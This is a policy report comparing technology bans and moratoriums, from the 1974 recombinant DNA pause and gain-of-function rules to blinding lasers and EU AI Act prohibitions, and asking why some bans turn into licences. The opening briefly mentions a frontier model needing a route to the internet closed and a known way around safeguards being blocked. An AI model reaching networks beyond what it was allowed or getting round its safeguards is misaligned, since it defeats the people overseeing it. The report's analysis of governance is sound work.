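Both companies have acknowledged that stopping alone is difficult. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It weakened that promise in February 2026, citing what could happen if one developer paused and others did not, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says its own halt hurt it competitively. It has since proposed common thresholds that no developer could pass without showing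 that its safeguards work, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal does not specify the exact thresholds.

The halts were also short partly because engineers had specific problems to fix. OpenAI had to close a route to the internet, and Anthropic had to block a known way around its safeguards. Campaigners for a longer pause want developers to show that far more capable systems will be safe and controllable, and fixing specific problems like these would not show that.

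## Bans and moratoriums on other technologies

In 1974, competing molecular biology laboratories stopped certain experiments at the same time, something AI developers have not done. Within two years, a licensing regime replaced their moratorium. A 2014 American pause on research that makes pathogens more dangerous also ended in licensing, but the government has since moved back towards a ban. The 1995 treaty ban on blinding laser weapons has never become a licensing regime. Bans on technologies other than AI can therefore also become licensing regimes, and licensing regimes can move back towards bans.

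### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They often put it into bacteria, which copy it as they divide. In the early 1970s, researchers began to worry that they might accidentally give a common gut bacterium a toxin gene or part of a cancer-causing virus.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The deferral was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter did not name anyone to judge whether either condition had been met.

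About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines.

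The NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA research set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. One standard for these bacteria allowed no more than one in 100 million to be capable of passing on the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Each institution had to set up a committee to check its facilities and procedures. Six kinds of experiment remained forbidden, including deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. A 1978 revision let the director of NIH approve exceptions, so these experiments could be licensed too.

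NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as nobody fell ill and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed little or no federal review. But the local committees survived. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, institutions with NIH funding must still approve containment and safety practices before such research begins. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the system to all biohazards, including natural pathogens, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The comment period closed in October.

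Most of the people who wanted to do these experiments had asked for the pause themselves. They generally stood to lose only a few months, and hardly any companies depended on the technique yet. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, people outside the field reached much the same result as the scientists, which suggests that the moratorium did not become a licence only because scientists were judging their own case. In July 1976 the city council, which was much more suspicious of the research than the scientists were, imposed its own three-month moratorium on experiments at the higher containment levels and later extended it. A panel of residents from outside the field recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, which the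 council wrote into an ordinance in February 1977.

Breaches were hard to detect because NIH had no inspectors in laboratories. The field was small enough for researchers to hear about each other's work, but they did not always report breaches. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified version. The public learned of this months later from a news report in Science.

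### The 2014 pause on pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but in studies published in 2012, two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways are similar to ours. The work prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

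On October 17, 2014, after several unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects they thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

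The pause would end once the government adopted a new policy on funding and conducting this research, without anyone having to show that the experiments were safe. It could have led to a permanent ban, but when officials announced it, they already anticipated risk assessment methods that they could apply to "the approval and conduct of individual experiments". The government had more or less planned a licensing regime on the day it announced the moratorium. It expected to finish the new policy in less than a year, but took more than three.

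The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its review framework in December 2017. Before funding a project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, HHS agencies had to refer it to a department-level group. NIH referred four projects between 2018 and July 2025. GAO found that researchers changed three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and that HHS did not fund the fourth.

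Four referrals in seven years could mean that the review was strict enough to discourage proposals. An NIH committee let researchers drop the troublesome part of a project instead of going through department-level review, so some risky experiments may have been abandoned without being counted. The low number could also mean that the definition was too narrow to catch experiments it should have covered. NIH was supporting 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year on a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, although work with a dangerous pathogen doesn't always involve enhancing it.

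The best-known dispute over the definition concerns an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to cells, from eight coronaviruses and inserted them into another bat coronavirus. Critics think the pause and the later review should have covered the work. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the review applied, according to the Congressional Research Service.

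Virologists and some of the public health officials who funded this research wanted it done. They argued that it could reveal dangerous mutations before they appeared in nature and help scientists prepare vaccines. The eight experts GAO interviewed split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven agreed that it carries safety and security risks. When it came to outbreaks, seven could not name one that the research had definitely caused, while the eighth considered it responsible for COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

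### From review back to prohibition

In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready. By that September, the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025). The policy came out in July 2026, 14 months after the order.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Work that only might have such a result counts as "potential" dangerous research, which agencies can fund after an independent body reviews it and recommends going ahead.

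A virologist who wants to find out which mutations would let a flu virus resist a drug must first weigh the risks and benefits with a university committee. If a funding agency is interested, the virologist and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan that changes the experiment to avoid any dangerous result. The review body then aims to make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an expedited case. If it concludes that the revised experiment falls outside the definition of dangerous research, the agency may fund the work.

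Under the U.S. rules on risky pathogen research, no official has a general power to fund research that meets the definition, so this part of the policy is a real ban. But a footnote says reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Deciding whether the ban applies therefore takes some of the same judgment as deciding whether to grant a permit. This may be why Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

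The suspension remains in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy gave them 90 days to set up the body, but it has two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (mid-November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (mid-January 2027) in another. Forty projects that NIH suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a magazine article. Scientists quoted there object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

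Detection depends mostly on researchers' honesty. They must declare in writing whether their project is covered, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university, but it does little to deter a company that takes no federal money. The prohibition doesn't cover privately funded work, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector accounts for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

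The pause on the research became a licensing regime, which later became a partial ban. The pandemic probably explains much of the shift to a partial ban. Suspicion that a laboratory had caused COVID-19 gave opponents of the research a large public following, while its defenders were mainly scientists who depended on government grants.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed banning blinding laser weapons in 1973. The United States resisted until September 1995, a few weeks before a conference in Vienna adopted a ban. The ban is a protocol to the convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons.

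The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is a narrow ban. It prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also prohibits countries from transferring such weapons to anyone. These provisions do not forbid countries to develop or store them.

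The protocol banning blinding laser weapons still lets armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors. A soldier can even fire a laser at a tank's gunsight and blind the gunner looking through it without breaking the protocol, provided the weapon was not designed to blind the naked eye. The United States, with British support, insisted on an exemption for incidental injuries, including those from lasers aimed at optical equipment. Campaigners said this amounted to not regulating the weapons at all (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). The Red Cross had wanted a much simpler rule: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited."

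About a month before the protocol on blinding laser weapons, the US Army awarded the first production contract for a hand-held laser, in a programme it expected to cost $250 million. The laser's official purpose was to disable optical devices, but Human Rights Watch had obtained an Army legal review showing that it could also burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on October 12, although its lawyers could probably have argued that the protocol allowed it.

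Several things made the ban acceptable. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Army, the Marines and special forces had all asked for small laser weapons, so Lodal was right only if other lasers could meet their needs, which the exemptions helped ensure. American soldiers were also potential victims, since a Chinese company had begun openly marketing a laser to injure or dizzy enemy troops. Fifty-one members of Congress had also urged the Pentagon to renounce deliberate blinding.

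The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons allows nobody to authorise exceptions, and it has no end date, so it needs no conditions for resuming use. It also has no inspectors. A breach might come to light through soldiers with burned retinas, or through leaked design documents, since a weapon's legality depends on what its designers intended. No army is confirmed to have used such a weapon in war since 1995. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the ban caused the restraint, because armies may not have wanted the weapons much anyway.

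### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The clearest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is the money involved. The Army's laser programme was worth $250 million in total, while Nvidia lost billions over the licence requirement for a single chip. Recombinant DNA became the basis of a large industry only after the rules were in place. An AI moratorium would have to stop companies that already earn billions from the technology.

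Governments also have less control over AI research than they had over biology. NIH could halt a project by withholding a grant. Frontier developers fund training with money from investors and customers, so a government would need to pass a law or use a power such as export control to stop them.

An AI ban can involve fewer actors than a ban on another technology. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function virus research affected 14 institutions, and even fewer companies train frontier models, so a pause on training would have few participants to monitor, though they compete more fiercely than most virologists do. Police facial recognition is much harder to monitor because the United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and any of them can ask another to run a search.

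A ban is also harder to enforce when the technology is easy to copy. Biology already has part of this problem, because bacteria copy themselves and scientists can rebuild some viruses from a published genetic sequence. That work still takes a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run an AI model whose weights are public. Lasers are the least like AI in this respect, since an army that wants a thousand of them has to build or buy each one. A software update, however, might turn a whole fleet of legal drones into autonomous weapons.

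## AI prohibitions that have held so far

Some bans on AI uses have stayed bans. Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited social scoring, indiscriminate scraping of face images, and emotion recognition at work and school. In 2026, EU lawmakers added a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The United States and China have also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These cases, along with the surviving American city bans on facial recognition, are evidence against the claim that AI bans turn into licences. But a ban is much weaker evidence if few people wanted to do what it forbids, because then nobody has much reason to attack it.

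### Three EU bans without a permit procedure

The three bans in force since 2025 are in Article 5, which also contains the ban on live facial recognition. Each of the three covers selling a system as well as using it. The quotations in the table come from the original text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act.

| | What Article 5 prohibits | Exceptions in the text |
|---|---|---|
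| Social scoring | AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment that is either in an unrelated social context or "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity" | None |
| Face scraping | AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by collecting face images from the internet or CCTV in an "untargeted" way | None |
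| Emotion recognition | AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions" | Systems intended for "medical or safety reasons" |

No court or agency can permit any of these practices, whereas a judge can approve a live face search. The European Commission cannot loosen the bans by itself either. It can amend certain technical parts of the Act, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) does not list Article 5 among them. Parliament and the national governments would have to pass an amendment. American officials, by contrast, loosened their policy on chip exports with a six-page notice.

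The European Commission's guidelines can influence how strictly regulators apply the bans, but the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the bans cover, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. Regulators have been able to impose these fines only since August 2025, so complaints have had little time to lead to penalties. Even with more time, a low number of fines could mean either that companies obey the bans or that nobody checks.

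### Social scoring

"Social scoring" usually means a government system that rates every citizen and restricts the travel or job prospects of those with low scores. No EU government ran such a system, and hardly any politician would have defended one, so banning it required nobody to give anything up.

The wording also covers narrower practices that did exist. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a tax authority that looks for child benefit fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops payments and demands the money back. The example closely follows a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority drove many families into debt. The guidelines also cite SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system that a court ruled unlawful in 2020, and a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, which the government abandoned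 after a constitutional ruling. All of these ended under other laws before the ban took effect, though the ban may deter similar systems in the future.

The ban on social scoring grew stricter during the negotiations, unlike the proposed ban on live facial recognition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, while the final text also covers companies. For example, an insurer would break the ban by using unrelated spending data from a bank to set the price of life insurance. Insurers and lenders stand to lose money from such a rule, so the ban is most likely to constrain them.

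How much they lose depends on what counts as unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate. The guidelines do not prohibit ordinary credit scoring if it relies on income, expenses and other relevant financial facts. They also let an insurer charge more when a device in a customer's car shows dangerous driving. A city could not use AI scores that penalize late library books to cut residents' benefits, but it could check benefit claims against relevant, lawfully collected data.

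If a regulator investigates, the company or agency must show that its scoring is legitimate. One way is to comply with a law that specifies which data are relevant to the purpose. A government that wanted a new kind of score could therefore try to pass such a law, and the score might then fall outside the ban. The law would still have to satisfy EU law, including its proportionality requirement, but the ban could weaken this way without anyone creating a licence or amending Article 5.

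### Scraping faces

The guidelines illustrate the scraping ban with a company that copies photographs from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, converts each face into a mathematical representation, and lets customers search the collection. The description fits Clearview AI, which lobbied against Virginia's facial recognition law.

European regulators were already fining Clearview before the ban took effect. The data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The European Commission also concludes that untargeted scraping for face databases would have no legal basis under EU data protection law. The AI Act therefore mostly repeated an existing prohibition and raised the maximum fine. This does little to solve the main difficulty, which is that Clearview is an American company and denies that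 European data protection law applies to it.

The ban is also narrow. "Untargeted" means collecting faces indiscriminately, so investigators can still scrape the web for pictures of one suspect or a group of trafficking victims, but they cannot evade the rule by assembling a general database one group at a time. The ban does not cover databases that developers use only to train or test AI models, without identifying anyone. It also does not cover face databases that existed before February 2025, as long as nobody expands them by scraping, though data protection law still applies.

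European police forces lost little from the ban because they can still build databases from their own mugshots, which helps explain why national governments accepted it so easily in 2023. The ban has held, but most of what it forbids was already illegal, and few European organisations depended on the banned practice.

### Emotions at work and school

The ban on emotion recognition is better evidence that an AI prohibition can last even when it costs someone money. Companies were selling software to assess job applicants, detect bored employees and monitor whether pupils were paying attention. Employers had reasons to buy it, and no earlier EU law had specifically banned it.

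But HireVue, an American recruitment company, had already announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, and Microsoft had begun withdrawing its emotion recognition tools in 2022. The science was weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and the same person may do so differently from one day to the next. Because the products might not work, fewer people defended them. Vendors could also keep selling to other customers, because the ban covers only workplaces and education.

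Under the EU's AI Act, a call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices. It may record that an employee raised their voice, as long as the software does not infer an emotion from it. Detecting tiredness is also allowed, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice, so it would not cover software that judges an employee's mood from the words in an email.

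Software that detects anger in the *customers'* voices is probably legal too, because it does not monitor anyone at work. The Act classifies emotion recognition that falls outside the ban as high-risk.

The exception for medical or safety reasons is the part most open to abuse. Employers can use it without asking anyone first, so a company could claim that a system that tracks workers' stress is a safety measure and wait to see whether a regulator objects. If that became common, the ban would weaken, and the change would be harder to detect than a licensing regime, which at least produces applications to count.

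### What the 2026 amendment changed

Lawmakers passed the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to make the Act easier to comply with. Businesses had complained about overlapping rules, and the technical standards they needed were late. Lawmakers postponed the main duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. They also moved machinery out of most of the Act and into separate rules for that industry. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, reported that critics said Europe was giving in to large technology companies.

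The amendment removed none of the prohibitions and added two. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without the person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The national governments added a version in March 2026, and Parliament put forward its own, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both were responding to sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X.

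So legislators used the same law to relax rules for thousands of businesses and tighten one that burdened very few. The makers of "nudifier" apps had no respectable allies, and their victims were easy to identify with. This fits Olson's account of lobbying, though a small group with a lot to lose can still fail if no politician wants to be seen helping it.

Companies that make general image generators had more at stake, and the final text accommodates them. It treats three situations differently:

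- A company may not sell an app whose intended purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent, whatever safeguards it adds.
- A company may sell a general image generator that could foreseeably be used this way without major technical changes, but only if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and corrects misuse that people report.
- A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Someone who makes landscapes with a badly protected image generator does nothing wrong.

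For general image generators, the ban works like a safety standard. The Official Journal of the European Union suggests measures such as cleaning training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Under its test, these measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. No authority approves the safeguards before release, so this isn't a licensing regime. Developers judge their own safeguards and risk a fine if a regulator later disagrees.

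Under the consent rule, permission comes from the person in the picture rather than an official. For child abuse material, consent is irrelevant. The only exception is for activities that national law already allows, such as police investigations and tests of whether an AI system can be made to produce the material.

Two gaps could weaken the ban. The Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would probably face criminal law rather than this ban. The condition about major technical changes may also protect developers who publish a model's weights if removing the safeguards takes substantial work, even though others can copy the altered model once one person has done that work.

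The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They carry the same maximum fines as the older ones (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The Dutch lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak had promised that nudifier apps would no longer be widely available in the EU by the end of the year. It is too early to tell whether that has happened. Unlike the ban on scoring every citizen, this one prohibits something that many people were actually doing, and regulators could test it by checking whether the apps are still on sale.

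### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Many governments that agree on little else agree that a machine should never decide to start a nuclear war. In 2022, the Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, set up no inspections, and did not cover Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

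American law is weaker than these statements suggest. Under the defence law for the 2025 fiscal year, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This policy guides officials, but it does not forbid anything as clearly as a ban would. Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House tried and failed to pass an explicit ban in 2023.

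The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 defence bill would categorically prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. It would also let the Pentagon keep approving other autonomous weapons through its senior review, a licensing regime that would cover nearly everything except nuclear launch. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

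The nuclear ban probably would not stop anything the American military plans to do. No general gains by handing the launch decision to software, no president wants to lose control of it, and no company depends on selling such a system. In the 1980s, though, the Soviet Union saw a reason to automate much of the process. It built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, but reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might be tempted to automate that step too.

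Military planners are more likely to want AI for work before a launch, such as interpreting warning data or choosing targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out. A president could therefore make the final decision in a few minutes, based on a warning and a target list that software had produced. As with blinding lasers, governments have been most willing to ban the use they could most easily do without. A ban on AI in nuclear targeting would be a harder test, because armed forces might want that use.

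## What explains why some bans weaken and others hold

Bans have weakened most often when the people who wanted the banned activity also had power over the rule. They have held when few people wanted the activity, or when the ban left people another way to get most of what they wanted from it. Some cases break this pattern, and thirteen cases are too few to isolate a single cause.

### Thirteen cases compared

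Each row starts from the strictest version that supporters passed or seriously proposed.

| Ban | Final rule | Who wanted the activity | Who could block or undo the ban | Event that changed opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans: police facial recognition (2020) | Searches for listed crimes, with a supervisor's approval | Police, mayor, some civic groups | Council majority | Rise in murders | Licence |
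| Virginia: local police facial recognition (2021) | Searches under statewide conditions | Police, vendors | State legislature | Rise in crime | Licence |
| EU: live facial recognition (Parliament's 2023 position) | Ban, with approval possible for listed purposes | National governments, for their police | National governments | None | Licence for listed purposes |
| US: advanced chip sales to China (2022) | Case-by-case licences for some chips, plus a tariff | Nvidia, Chinese developers | US administration | None; the president changed course | Licence |
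| Recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Approval by local committees | Molecular biologists | NIH and the biologists | Years in which nobody fell ill | Licence |
| US: enhanced pathogen research (2014) | Case-by-case review, then a ban on funding the most dangerous work | Virologists, some health officials | US government | COVID-19 | Licence, then partial ban |
| Frontier AI training (2023 letter) | State laws on safety reporting | AI developers | Legislatures, governors | Incidents in 2026, which revived interest in stricter rules | Transparency law |
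| Autonomous weapons (campaign since 2013) | Plan to write an instrument by 2028 | Major armed forces | Any party to the convention | War in Ukraine, which raised military demand | Continued talks |
| California: facial recognition on police body cameras (2019) | No ban since January 2023 | Police | Opponents of renewal | Reports of retail theft | Lapse |
| Other American city bans on police facial recognition (since 2019) | Mostly unchanged | Police | Councils, voters | Murder of George Floyd | Surviving ban |
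| EU: social scoring, face scraping, emotion recognition at work and school (2025) | Unchanged | Some employers, insurers and vendors | Parliament or national governments | None | Surviving ban |
| EU: "nudifier" tools (2026) | In force since December 2 | App makers and their users | Parliament or national governments | Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | Surviving ban |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Narrow ban | Parts of the US military | Any party to the convention | A Chinese company marketed a laser for use against troops | Surviving ban |

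Six of the thirteen cases produced a licensing regime, though the pathogen rules have since moved back towards a ban. In four, the ban survives. The other three led to a transparency law, unfinished talks and a lapse. These totals depend heavily on how cases are defined. About twenty city bans form a single case, and counting each separately would make survival by far the most common outcome.

### Organised users and vendors

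Olson's theory predicts that police forces and vendors, who each have a lot to gain, will outlast a public whose members each lose a little. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, similarly argues that AI regulation will drift towards what concentrated industry groups prefer, because they have more resources than the public and more reason to use them. Virginia, where vendors lobbied for the looser law of 2022, fits this prediction well.

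New Orleans fits this pattern less well. The council sided with the mayor and "a number of civic groups" over privacy advocates, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). So part of the public wanted the facial recognition searches, and the ban's defenders included national organisations with professional staff.

Concentrated interests sometimes lose, as Nvidia did when the government required a licence for its H20 chip. But Nvidia won case-by-case review for a more powerful chip within a year, so the theory may predict a rule's direction over several years better than it predicts any one decision.

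### Research on industry influence

Three recent studies examine how companies influence AI policy in general. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. This definition excludes lobbying alone and harmful laws that industry did not influence.

Researchers conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, recruiting none of them from companies developing general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Companies steer legislators towards some problems and away from others, for example by arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence through academia in ten. Most did not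 think companies had captured American AI policy yet. The interviews show what well-placed people had noticed, but not that a law would have been stricter without the companies' influence.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tactics into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The study does not try to measure how often the tactics succeed, and the coding required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. One category is governments "adopting industry framing", which can be hard to distinguish from honest agreement.

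*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined only written comments to American federal agencies. It extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

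That result is reassuring only about the comments, since a company that gets its way in a private meeting doesn't need to cite anything. The study also excluded more than 10,000 short submissions, most of them from individuals, so it leaves out much of the diffuse public Olson described.

The three studies are good evidence that companies try to shape AI rules, but much weaker evidence that these efforts turn bans into licences, because none was designed to compare the two.

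### Do incumbents want licences?

Companies that sold facial recognition often preferred rules to bans. By 2018, Microsoft was asking governments to regulate the technology, according to *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (2019). In 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year to give policymakers time to write rules, as *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (2021) describes.

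The idea that companies accept licensing when a ban seems possible and oppose it otherwise does not fit frontier AI developers well. It could explain why OpenAI endorsed licensing soon after the 2023 letter calling for a pause and later turned against it. But OpenAI did not return to licensing in 2026, when a moratorium bill was before Congress.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Ball worries more that other interest groups, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, could press a central AI regulator to hold back products that compete with them. Ball opposes such a regulator and promotes an alternative, but the point helps explain why an incumbent might fear a licensing authority.

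The use of regulation to limit competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One interviewee said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. Another, interviewed in early 2024, thought AI developers had no reason to seek protection because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, but they have since done so.

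### When the government is the user

The best evidence that governments protect their own uses of AI comes from two campaigns over the same article of the EU's AI Act. In 2023, France led the effort to keep police uses legal, and Spain defended predictive policing. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), the Investigate Europe article on the leaked minutes, also quotes a French document from November 2023. The document called it "very important" that police could search for people expressing a religious belief or political opinion, if those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Greece wanted prisons and border zones excluded from any ban.

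In February 2026, France and Spain asked for Article 5 of the AI Act to include a new ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, according to Stieffatre's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*. Both governments had resisted bans on tools their police wanted, but no ministry needed a tool for making sexual deepfakes.

The comparison is imperfect because the deepfakes had caused a scandal and had sympathetic victims. A government can also oppose a ban on something it does not want to use. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Finland objected to adding any new prohibitions, mainly because they could delay an amendment that businesses needed before August.

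American city councils are the clearest exception to the pattern of states exempting themselves, since they banned a tool that their own police wanted. Those police have to persuade council members to change a ban. In the EU, the governments responsible for the police voted on the law themselves. Whether a state exempts itself may therefore depend on which part of it writes the rule.

### Crises

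Rising crime made the New Orleans ban harder to defend. Homicide reports there were 67 percent higher over two years than over the previous two, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). But murders rose across the United States in 2020 and 2021, and nearly every other city with a ban kept it, so rising crime was clearly not enough by itself to weaken a ban.

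Crises have also produced bans and made them stricter. The murder of George Floyd led to many of the city bans, Grok's deepfakes led to the EU's ban on nudifier tools, and COVID-19 turned many Americans against risky pathogen research. Whether people wanted to restrict a technology or lift a ban on it depended on which they blamed for the crisis. The European Parliament gave up its full ban on live facial recognition without any comparable emergency.

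### Voting rules

Russia could hold up the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons because the convention in Geneva works by consensus. The same convention adopted the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 under the same rule, so the rule prevents a ban only when a country chooses to block it.

Campaigners can also leave a forum where one country can block a ban. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left after one failed attempt and got treaties elsewhere. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two cycles of review conferences over ten years, partly because the pandemic disrupted its work.

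A veto protects whatever rule is already in force. It keeps autonomous weapons legal, and it would make the AI Act's prohibitions hard to repeal, since Parliament and the national governments would both have to agree. The legislators who reversed the bans in New Orleans and Virginia needed only an ordinary vote. Opponents of California's body camera ban didn't need a vote at all, because they could let it expire.

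Demand and voting rules together explain more than either does alone, but they don't explain why police have tolerated so many city bans on facial recognition. Police may tolerate them partly because officers can often get results from another agency. The bans on blinding lasers and emotion recognition likewise let armies and vendors keep other uses of the technology. Bans are easier to keep when they leave most of the demand unaffected, so the survival of these bans is less impressive.

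### The selection problem

People who write about why bans weaken tend to start with the ones that did, because a council that quietly keeps its ban gives reporters nothing to write about. A Reuters headline in May 2022 referred to "U.S. cities", but the story's leading examples were two states and one city, New Orleans. *Smart Cities* (2023) states that "many" of the governments that had curbed facial recognition were undoing their restrictions amid a surge in crime, which was wrong for cities.

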